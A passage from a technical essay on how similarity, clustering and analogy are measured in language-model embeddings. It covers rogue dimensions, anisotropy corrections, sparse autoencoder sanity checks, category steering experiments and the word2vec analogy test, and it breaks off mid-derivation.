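They averaged each term over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. Then they deleted the dimension with the largest average, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

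| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

The four transformers have 768 dimensions each, so each dimension would account for about 0.13% if all contributed equally. In BERT's layer 11, one dimension almost entirely determines which pairs count as similar. GPT-2 seems less dependent on a single dimension, but the last figure falls to 23.2% when three dimensions are removed.

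These "rogue dimensions", as Timkey and van Schijndel call them, are highly sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text. They also affect the models' output much less than they affect cosine similarity. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predicted probabilities.

### Four vectors with one large coordinate

Invented vectors for four words show the problem and the usual remedy:

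- cat = (50, 5, 2)
- dog = (50, 4, 1)
- loan = (50, 1, 4)
- debt = (50, 2, 5)

The first coordinate is the same for all four vectors and much larger than the other two. The mean of the vectors is (50, 3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2, −1), (0, 1, −2), (0, −2, 1) and (0, −1, 2).

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.9996 | 0.80 |
| loan, debt | 0.9996 | 0.80 |
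| cat, loan | 0.9960 | −1.00 |
| cat, debt | 0.9964 | −0.80 |
| dog, loan | 0.9964 | −0.80 |
| dog, debt | 0.9960 | −1.00 |

Before centring, the related pairs had the highest cosines, but only by three or four thousandths. After centring, the difference is obvious. Centred vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines, and which pairs do depends on the other words in the sample. The value of −1 for "cat" and "loan" therefore doesn't mean that the two words are opposites.

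Centring fails if the large coordinate also varies a lot. Suppose it is 60 for "cat" and "loan" but 40 for "dog" and "debt", perhaps because of where the words stood in their sentences. After subtracting the mean, the cosine is −0.91 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.90 for "cat" and "loan". Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The first coordinate now counts no more than the other two. Both related pairs have a cosine of 0.20, and the unrelated pairs range from −0.33 to −0.87.

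Timkey and van Schijndel saw this difference in real models when they compared cosines with human similarity ratings on four sets of word pairs. Subtracting the mean improved the match in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. Standardising improved it nearly everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Earlier studies had found that late layers match human ratings poorly, but after standardising, late layers did about as well as middle ones, so the measure had caused the apparent loss, at least for word similarity.

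### Newer models

High baseline similarities persist in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random hidden states in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and the older OPT-6.7B. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models, and subtracts these averages before making comparisons.

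The same 0.99 can come from quite different geometries, which an average cosine can't distinguish. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer Holmström and colleagues examined, two components held 98% of the variance. In OPT-6.7B, it took 3,477 components to reach that share. OPT is more like the example with a constant 50, and Qwen3 is more like the one with 60 and 40. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports IsoScore alongside average cosine. IsoScore measures how evenly the vectors use the available dimensions and doesn't change when the mean shifts.

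Single coordinates can also reach very large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2, and values above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They therefore can't explain a high cosine between two ordinary words, but they can account for most of the total variance. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 2,600 in some coordinate and the rest have values near 0, that coordinate's variance is about 6,800. The model's other 4,095 coordinates, with standard deviations of around 0.5, have a combined variance of only about 1,000.

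Sun and colleagues set four of these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing. The model depends on these values, but they carry very little information about the particular text, so it is reasonable to discount them when comparing meanings.

Not every model depends on massive activations this way. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on newer models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity from 7.26 to over 18,000 in Llama 3.2 3B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4, and OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, still describe the phenomenon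 as pervasive. They trace it to one feed-forward layer, where a single input coordinate triggers the huge outputs when its value is extreme enough.

### When a different measure does better

Researchers can also change the measure instead of repairing the vectors. A rank-based measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within its vector, from smallest to largest, then correlates the two lists of ranks. If a vector's largest coordinate is 2,600, it has the same effect as if it were only slightly larger than the second largest.

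Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. Each measure was scored by its rank correlation with human labels on seven datasets of sentence pairs. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, cosine averaged 0.324 and the rank-based measure scored 0.053 higher. In the other ten, mostly models trained to produce sentence embeddings, cosine averaged 0.602 and the best alternative scored 0.001 higher. Euclidean distance was no better than cosine in either group.

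Parupudi then deleted the top ten principal components. In the nine concentrated models, cosine's score rose to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Deleting ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the effect was specific to the dominant directions. The study is one author's preprint on short, mostly English texts, and the gain is modest. But it distinguishes high average similarity between random sentences from variance concentrated in a few coordinates, both of which are called "anisotropy". Random sentences had an average cosine of 0.707 in multilingual-E5-large, yet cosine worked well there because no coordinate dominated. In Qwen2.5-7B the average was only 0.572, but one coordinate held 15% of the variance and rank-based measures did better than cosine.

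Removing dominant directions can also remove meaning. In the ten well-spread models, the same deletion lowered cosine's score by 0.014. In the four-word example, 90% of the variance left after centring lies along the direction that separates animals from money, and deleting that direction gives "cat" and "dog" a cosine of −1. More generally, according to work cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), a perfectly even space isn't always compatible with clusters.

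Word frequency also distorts the measure. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) ran a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning and found that the cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. At that rate, if one word is 1,000 times as frequent as another, the cosine between two uses of it with the same meaning would be roughly 0.1 lower.

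### Can cosine be arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection. The researchers study linear recommender models, which give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item vector by 10 and divide that of every user vector by 10, every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, and so does every prediction. But the two item vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. If the rescaling also leaves the training objective unchanged, the data give no reason to prefer one cosine over the other.

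Whether training fixes the scaling of the embeddings depends on regularisation, the penalty it places on large values. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the two embedding tables leaves the scaling free. A separate penalty on each table fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique, but doesn't guarantee that they are the best guide to meaning. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five known clusters, different permitted rescalings gave visibly different similarities between the same items.

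A language model also scores tokens with a dot product, between the final hidden state and an output vector. Considering that step alone, one could rescale the output vectors and compensate in the hidden states. A real model has less freedom, because it normalises its hidden states and may share one table between input and output, and training often penalises large weights as well. Steck and colleagues say they expect similar or worse problems in deep models, but they prove their result only for linear ones. What carries over is that training for dot products gives no guarantee that cosine tracks meaning. (The same freedom makes the choice of inner product matter for claims about directions.)

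Bouhsine replies that the problem is a mismatch between how the vectors are trained and how they are compared. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the rescaling is ruled out because it would change the lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help, because training has already fixed a scaling. This is a good defence of cosine for sentence-embedding models trained directly on it, but it doesn't apply to the hidden states of an ordinary language model.

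### Comparing whole tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems even when their vectors have different numbers of dimensions. For 50 words, a researcher computes the distance between every pair in a model, which gives 1,225 distances, and then obtains distances for the same pairs from a second model or from human ratings. The score is the correlation between the two lists, so it is high when words that are far apart in one system also tend to be far apart in the other.

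A coordinate that is the same for every word has little effect on the correlation between human ratings and cosine distances, because correlation ignores constant shifts and changes of scale. If human raters put the related pairs in the four-word example at distance 1 and the others at distance 5, the correlation with the cosine distances is 0.99 both before and after centring. But a large coordinate that varies from word to word can still dominate the correlation.

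A permutation test again checks whether chance could produce such a score. The researcher shuffles the words in only one table and recomputes the correlation, perhaps 10,000 times. Each word's row and column must move together, since distances that share a word are not independent. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one.

Four words can be ordered in only 24 ways, and eight of those orders keep "cat" with "dog" and "loan" with "debt". The correlation of 0.99 therefore has a p-value of 8/24, or one in three, so a neat pattern among so few words is not good evidence.

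Each recomputation must repeat any choices the researcher made. If the reported score comes from the best pair of layers, each shuffle must also search all the layers and keep its best score, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does. The shuffle can also hold a confound fixed, as the control for position did with the chain-of-thought probes. Holmström and colleagues compared 21 models from five families and ran a second test that shuffled scores only within each family. Similarly, shuffling words only among others of similar frequency would hold frequency fixed.

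These corrections can overturn a finding. Many researchers had reported that different neural networks converge on similar representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper inflates the usual similarity scores. When the scores were calibrated against a permutation null, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. Agreement about which items are near neighbours largely remained, but not agreement about the distances between them.

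### Why a picture of clusters is weak evidence

Many papers support claims about nearness with a plot that reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the two directions of greatest variance, which rogue dimensions often control. Bihani and Rayz found that the top two components of BERT and XLNet largely reflected word frequency, so words could form groups on such a plot by how common they are. In Parupudi's plot, GPT-2's sentence vectors fall almost on a line. A PCA plot can also hide real structure. In the models where two components held 98% of the variance, Holmström and colleagues found that information about a text's language lay largely outside those two components.

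t-SNE and UMAP work differently. Both try to keep each point's near neighbours close by on the page, and largely give up on preserving longer distances. t-SNE also adjusts its scale to the local density of points, so a tight cluster and a loose one can come out the same size. The gaps between clusters are therefore hard to interpret, and some settings produce convincing clumps from random noise. If the original distances mostly reflect punctuation or position, the plot will faithfully show neighbours in punctuation or position.

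Such plots are useful for finding patterns, which should then be tested in the full space. This involves choosing the groups in advance, standardising the vectors, and comparing distances within and between groups against a permutation null.

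## Do related concepts lie near each other?

A cluster is a group of vectors that lie closer to each other than to the other vectors in the same space. Researchers often look for clusters with an algorithm called k-means. The researcher picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres in the space. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres:

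$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x \in c} \|x-\mu_c\|^2$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$. k-means divides any data into k groups, even random noise, so the clusters are evidence of meaningful structure only if they match something the algorithm was not given, such as the categories people use.

### Four ways for words to be related

Words can end up in the same cluster for at least four reasons.

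| What the words share | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | "knee", "neck" and "thigh" are all body parts |
| Topic | "medication", "bacteria" and "pharmaceutical" all come up in medicine |
| Grammar | "quickly", "often" and "here" are all adverbs |
| Spelling or capitalisation | "nation", "station" and "ration" end in the same letters |

Words with related meanings often share grammar and spelling too. "Destroyed", "arrested" and "attacked" all describe harm, but they are also past-tense verbs that end in "-ed". If they form a cluster, any of these similarities could be the reason.

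Opposites are harder to tell apart because they appear in so many of the same contexts. "Hot" and "cold" differ only in which end of the temperature scale they name, and the surrounding words often don't show which end is meant. Nearness can therefore be evidence that two words share a topic, but not that they are synonyms.

Researchers can test some of these explanations by removing the shared property. Durstewitz and Buehler deleted the defined word from people's definitions, and the definitions still grouped by concept, so the remaining grouping could not come from repeating that word. Their results held across three models, but all three were sentence-embedding models, which developers train to place similar texts near each other.

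### Clusters in RoBERTa's input table

Grindrod and Grindrod ran k-means with 200 clusters on the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa-base, which don't depend on context, and read through the results. The clusters contained between 1 and 1,524 tokens. They set aside 74 that consisted of symbols and word fragments or were small groups devoted to particular words. From the other 126, they listed 67 as the clearer examples of clusters with a shared meaning.

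Many of these clusters are hard to explain except by the meanings of their words. One has "legs", "knee", "neck", "thigh" and "muscles" nearest its centre, and others are mostly about clothing, countries, family members or music. The words in some clusters share a topic rather than a category, such as the medical cluster that contains "medications" and "bacteria". One cluster contains words about combining ("partnership", "collaboration"), and another contains words about dividing ("split", "separated").

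Grammar and word form also strongly influence which words cluster together. Some clusters contain only adverbs, or only words ending in "-ing". Capitalisation splits words for colours and flavours into two clusters, one with "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Green" and the other with "orange", "chocolate" and "purple".

Opposites sometimes share a cluster, but not always. "Smaller" and "bigger" are in the same cluster, as are "northern" and "southern", and one cluster of emotion words contains both "sadness" and "excitement". But the negative adjectives "horrible" and "terrible" are in a different cluster from the positive "fantastic" and "amazing", even though all four have the same grammar and can often fill the same slot in a sentence. With fewer clusters, k-means might have merged the two groups.

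Labelling clusters by hand is a good way to find hypotheses, but a person looking for a common theme will often find one. Grindrod and Grindrod label one cluster "Commerce", but the words nearest its centre are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception". These are all abstract nouns ending in "-tion", and none is specifically about commerce. Another cluster, labelled "High register terms", has "esteem", "terrorism", "abortion", "commerce" and "significant" at its centre. All five are tokens without a leading space, which RoBERTa uses at the start of a text or directly after another piece of a word, as in "self-esteem", and that could be what they have in common. A stricter procedure would have several people label the clusters independently, with random groups of words mixed in, and count how often the random groups also received a label.

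The second part of the study depends less on the reader's judgement. Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words for properties such as valence, which is how pleasant a word is. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted the valence ratings into eight bins and compared each cluster's distribution with that of all rated words. If a share $p_j$ of all rated words falls in bin $j$, the probability that $m$ randomly drawn words have the counts $C_1,\dots,C_8$ is

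$$P(C\mid p)=\frac{m!}{C_1!\cdots C_8!}\prod_{j=1}^{8}p_j^{\,C_j}$$

They computed this for each cluster and for 100,000 random draws of the same size, and counted a cluster as sensitive to valence if its value was too low for the random draws to explain (p below 0.00005). The cluster with "horrible" and "terrible" has 340 rated words, of which 79% fall in the three least pleasant bins. Only 18% of all rated words do. The same test on four other properties gave these results:

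| Property | Tokens with a rating | Sensitive clusters (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness ("bicycle" is high, "justice" low) | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity (the word's form resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle") | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |

73 clusters were sensitive to at least one property. With 1,000 tests at that threshold, chance would produce about 0.05 false positives. A few of these results are still unreliable. Two of the six taboo clusters contain only one rated word each, and Grindrod and Grindrod themselves doubt the iconicity result, which may simply reflect the number of syllables in the words.

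They acknowledge that a cluster may reflect a correlate of the property rather than the property itself, but argue that grammar and word form alone could not produce these patterns. I find that convincing for valence but less so for concreteness. Nouns ending in "-tion" or "-ness" are mostly abstract, so a cluster based on those endings would have unusual concreteness scores even if the table stored nothing about meaning. Age of learning has a similar problem because it is related to word frequency. Random draws from all rated words don't control for either problem, but draws matched for part of speech and frequency would.

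Even so, the study rules out, at least for RoBERTa, the version of meaning eliminativism in which static embeddings contain only grammar and word form. It doesn't show that RoBERTa's later layers use the semantic information. The model also uses its embedding table to score its predictions, so the clusters may have formed for that purpose.

### Matching people's categories but not their sense of what is typical

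Comparing models with categories that psychologists fixed in advance avoids the problem of labelling by eye. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies of human categorisation published between 1973 and 1978. Each item, such as "chair" for furniture or "robin" for birds, has people's ratings of how typical it is of its category. The comparison covers more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

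For each model, they ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories. They used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the categories. This measure averages 0 for random groupings and equals 1 for identical ones. Static embeddings scored about 0.45 on average. For hidden states, they put each item into the sentence "This is a {word}." and scored every layer. The best layer reached about 0.55 on average. Picking the best of many layers favours the hidden states somewhat, but the average over all layers was also higher than the static score.

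Larger models did not do better in English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. GloVe and word2vec came close to the best layers of modern models. Models therefore seem able to learn the broad categories from fairly simple statistics about which words occur together. The categories do come from training, since agreement in OLMo-7B rose from near zero to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

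The results for typicality were much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so if distance tracked typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues correlated the cosine between each item and its category name with people's typicality ratings. In the static embeddings, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoder models. It was weaker still in the contextual layers that best grouped items into categories.

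This is good evidence against the strong claim that the closer two vectors are, the closer their concepts, but weaker evidence that the models lack information about typicality. Cosine similarity is sensitive to word frequency and to a few dominant dimensions, and a category name such as "bird" is used differently from the names of its members. Measuring distance to the average vector of all the bird words might give a different result, and a probe might find typicality along a direction that overall distance obscures.

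Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts efficiently while people keep a richer but less efficient structure. They score each grouping by adding the information it preserves about individual items to the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group, with a lower total counting as more efficient. The models' clusters score better than the human categories. But those clusters come from k-means, which works by minimising that same squared distance, so they have a built-in advantage over categories from any other source, and the comparison doesn't tell us much about how people think.

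### Breaking hidden states into features

Word lists can only show groupings that a researcher thought to include. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for concepts without a list. It is a small network that takes a hidden state $h$ and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i f_i d_i+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a direction in the model's embedding space, which researchers call a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. There are many more features than dimensions, often 16 to 64 times as many. Training minimises

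$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Some designs fix the number of active features instead. The hidden state of "bank" in a sentence about a river might be reconstructed as 4 times a "rivers" direction plus 2 times a "singular noun" direction. A person or another language model supplies these labels after reading the texts in which each feature is most active.

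Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used such a dictionary to test whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. One of their measures of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{Nc-ab}{\sqrt{ab\,(N-a)(N-b)}}$$

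Here $N$ is the total number of blocks, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of blocks where the first and the second feature are active, and $c$ is the number where both are. If each feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, both would be active in about 10 by chance, which gives $\phi=0$. If both are active in 60, $\phi=(1{,}000\cdot60-100\cdot100)/90{,}000\approx0.56$.

Li and colleagues first grouped the features by co-occurrence alone. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They then grouped the features again by the cosine between their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction.

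To check the agreement between groupings, the researchers shuffled the labels of the cosine-based groups. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled average. To check the classifier, they replaced the feature directions with random ones, and the real score was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions. These figures show that the link exists, but not how strong it is. With 16,000 features, shuffled scores barely vary, so even modest agreement would be hundreds of standard deviations above their average.

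The link also concerns very broad topics. Features that are active somewhere in the same 256 tokens need not belong to the same category. Part of the effect may also be mechanical. If two features have similar directions, the autoencoder may compute their activations from similar parts of the hidden state, so whatever activates one will tend to activate the other.

Li and colleagues also searched for parallelograms, the shape that word pairs form when they share an offset. They found mostly noise among the autoencoder's features, then turned to the hidden states of an early layer. There, using pairs such as Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern, they found that the largest component of the offsets mainly reflected word length. The length of "Switzerland", for example, distorted the parallelogram. They removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that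 best separate labelled groups relative to the variation within each group, and the parallelograms became much clearer. Some improvement was inevitable, because the method uses the relation labels to choose directions that bring pairs with the same relation together. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels, or testing it on word pairs left out of the fitting, would show how much of the improvement goes beyond this effect.

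### The same labels from a network with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether readable features are evidence that a model has learned concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated the feature.

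The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

That control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights still starts from the same static embedding whenever "cat" appears, and the residual stream carries it forward. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to "cat", which is very easy to describe, even though the network is untrained. Consistent with this, features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues find that a high average score for readable descriptions doesn't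 show that autoencoders learn anything extra from trained models, but they explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. Their tests included layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which Li and colleagues also studied. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for readable descriptions and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72, respectively.

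Nearness between two random directions is not evidence that two concepts are related, so passing the standard tests doesn't validate a dictionary's geometry. Li and colleagues' null with random directions still shows that their trained directions carry information about co-occurrence. But neither of their nulls tests whether the same link would appear in an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights.

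The dictionary may also be incomplete. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If real dictionaries are similar, a map of their features mostly shows common concepts.

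### Does the model use nearness?

There is one place where nearness must affect what a model produces. Since a token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with its output vector, any two tokens with output vectors $u$ and $v$ satisfy

$$|h\cdot u-h\cdot v|\le\|h\|\,\|u-v\|$$

If two tokens have output vectors that are close together, their scores will be close in any context. Anything that raises the score of "shark" will usually also raise the score of a token with a nearby output vector. No equally simple guarantee applies to hidden states in earlier layers, because later layers can amplify a small difference or remove a large one.

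In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to name as many different animals as they could. People tend to name animals in runs from one category, listing farm animals and then switching to sea animals, for example, and the models did the same. Leckie and colleagues counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it, using a standard set of categories from psychology.

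The study read the hidden states with a Jacobian lens, a linear map that turns a hidden state in a middle layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It counted how many of the 25 highest-scoring tokens were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As that count fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In all but one of the models tested, the count predicted switches better than the total number of animals left in the category. The correlation was modest, at 0.31 or lower. The scores of labels such as "water" also rose before the model switched to water animals.

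These findings are observational, so Leckie and colleagues also steered the models. They built a vector for a target category either by averaging the lens directions of the category's members or by taking the direction of a single label. They then added the vector to the hidden state while the model was in the middle of a different category. In Gemma-2-9B, the probability that the next animal belonged to the target category reached 0.68 with the members' vector and 0.45 with the label's.

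The 0.68 is less informative than it looks, because adding the members' vector raises the scores of the words that count as success almost directly. The vector comes from those words' own output vectors, and it worked best at layer 40 of 42, where little computation is left. Steering with a label is a better test, because adding the direction for "water" made the model name a water animal rather than just say "water". Label steering also worked best in the middle or middle-to-late layers of most models. Some of its effect may still be due to nearby output vectors.

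In a further experiment, they looked for a direction that signals a switch regardless of which category comes next. They fitted a classifier to hidden states from just before each item and tested it on categories it had not seen. In Gemma-2-9B it reached 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. Adding this direction at layer 26 raised the model's rate of switching from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.07. At the most effective layers, the effects differed significantly from those of random directions of the same size, although subtraction worked poorly in Llama 3.1 8B. The edit wasn't very selective. In the published example, the model stayed with farm animals after subtraction, but it also repeated "cow", "pig" and "goat" several times each when it was supposed to list different animals.

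Directions related to categories therefore influence what these models output next, at least when they list animals. This does not show that the models use the distance between concepts, because the experiment did not change that distance while holding everything else fixed. One could test this by moving the hidden state of "dolphin" closer to those of farm animals and checking whether this makes "cow" a more likely next animal than equally large moves in other directions do.

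### From clusters to "the model grasps meaning"

People sometimes take clusters as evidence that language models grasp what words mean. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Words with related meanings form clusters in a model's embedding spaces.
2. They do so because of their meanings, and not because of grammar, spelling or frequency.
3. The model uses this arrangement when it produces text.
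4. A system that uses an arrangement based on meaning grasps meaning.
5. So the model grasps meaning.

Premise 1 is well supported if "related" means "in the same broad category or topic", but the typicality results count against anything finer. K-means always returns clusters, and people are good at inventing labels for them, so clusters labelled by hand are weak evidence. However, this doesn't explain the agreement with categories that psychologists had published decades earlier, or why that agreement was near zero at the start of OLMo's training.

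The problem with premise 2 is that a model learns only from which words occur together. Opposites appear in similar contexts and often share clusters, so the arrangement may reflect use rather than meaning. One can reply that use and meaning overlap heavily, and that some clusters separate words by meaning where grammar does not distinguish them, such as "horrible" and "fantastic". This supports a weaker premise, that meaning is one of several things that shape the arrangement.

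One objection to premise 3 is that a model can contain information that doesn't affect its output. This objection fails for output vectors because, by the inequality above, close vectors always receive close scores. For hidden states, the steering results show that category directions can change a model's output, but they don't yet show that distances between concepts affect it.

Premise 4 is the weakest. A library that shelves related books together, and sends readers to the next shelf when a book is out, uses an arrangement based on meaning without understanding anything. GloVe is a real example, since it groups words about as well as modern language models but only fits counts of which words occur together. A defender can answer that a language model does far more with its clusters than a library or GloVe does, such as drawing inferences and answering questions. That may be right, but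 then the inferences and answers support the conclusion, and a critic would have to examine those. Grindrod and Grindrod avoid the dispute by stipulating that language models understand words in some sense and asking what that understanding consists of. On their approach, clusters help explain how a model processes words and are not needed as proof that it understands them.

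## Word analogies by vector arithmetic in word2vec and GloVe

The parallelogram rule completes the analogy "A is to B as C is to ?" with the word whose vector is nearest to B − A + C. It gets its name because the vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form the corners of a parallelogram if the offset from "man" to "woman" is the same as the offset from "king" to "queen".

The rule dates from 1973, 40 years before word2vec, when Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and relations are the differences between them, as Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. Rumelhart and Abrahamson used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a map so that their distances match a table of dissimilarities, and then modelled questions such as "rat is to pig as goat is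 to what?" by completing the parallelogram. Researchers found in 2013 that, surprisingly, vectors learned from text alone seemed to follow the same rule. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported the king and queen example that year, and Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) built a large test of such analogies in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*.

### The Google analogy test

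The test scores the answer

$$\hat D=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x\,\notin\,\{A,B,C\}}\ \cos(x,\;B-A+C)$$

where $x$ ranges over every word in the vocabulary except the three in the question. There are 8,869 semantic questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as "big is to biggest as small is to what?". They cover 14 relations. Mikolov and colleagues made the questions by listing word pairs for each relation and combining them two at a time, so 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counts as correct, and a synonym of the right answer is an error.

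Random guessing would score close to 0% on this test. Vectors from an older recurrent network scored 24.6%. The skip-gram version of word2vec, which predicts a word's neighbours from the word, scored 53.3% after training on 783 million words (50.0% on semantic questions and 55.9% on syntactic ones). The largest skip-gram model, with 1,000 dimensions and trained on 6 billion words, scored 65.6%.

Mikolov and colleagues also published a table of examples and estimated that these would score only about 60% under the exact-match rule. Given Japan and sushi, the arithmetic produced "bratwurst" for Germany but "tapas", which are Spanish, for France.

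### What happens if "king" is an allowed answer

Mikolov and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis that the formula excludes the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, repeated the test with those words allowed. The nearest word to B − A + C was C itself in 93% of cases, so the most likely answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" would be "king". In another 5% of cases, the nearest word was B.

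Excluding the input words is sensible when solving analogy puzzles, since a person would rule them out too. But it hides that the vector produced by the arithmetic is usually still closer to C than to the right answer.

One explanation is that the offset is too short to move far from C, as Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggest. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, reject this, because they found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their direction. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and let D be the correct answer. The landing point is closer to D than to C only if

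$$(C+B-A)\cdot(D-C)>0$$

Multiplying this out, and using $\|D-C\|^2=2-2\,C\cdot D$, gives

$$(B-A)\cdot(D-C)>\tfrac12\|D-C\|^2$$

If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must be greater than 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. This is demanding in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Two offsets with a cosine of 0.3 would be far more alike than chance predicts, and the arithmetic would still return C. Linzen's 93% therefore rules out nearly identical offsets for most pairs, but not a weaker regularity.

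### How much of the score comes from the nearest neighbour

Once the test excludes C, its close neighbours have a large advantage. With vectors of length 1, the rule ranks each candidate $x$ by

$$x\cdot C+x\cdot(B-A)$$

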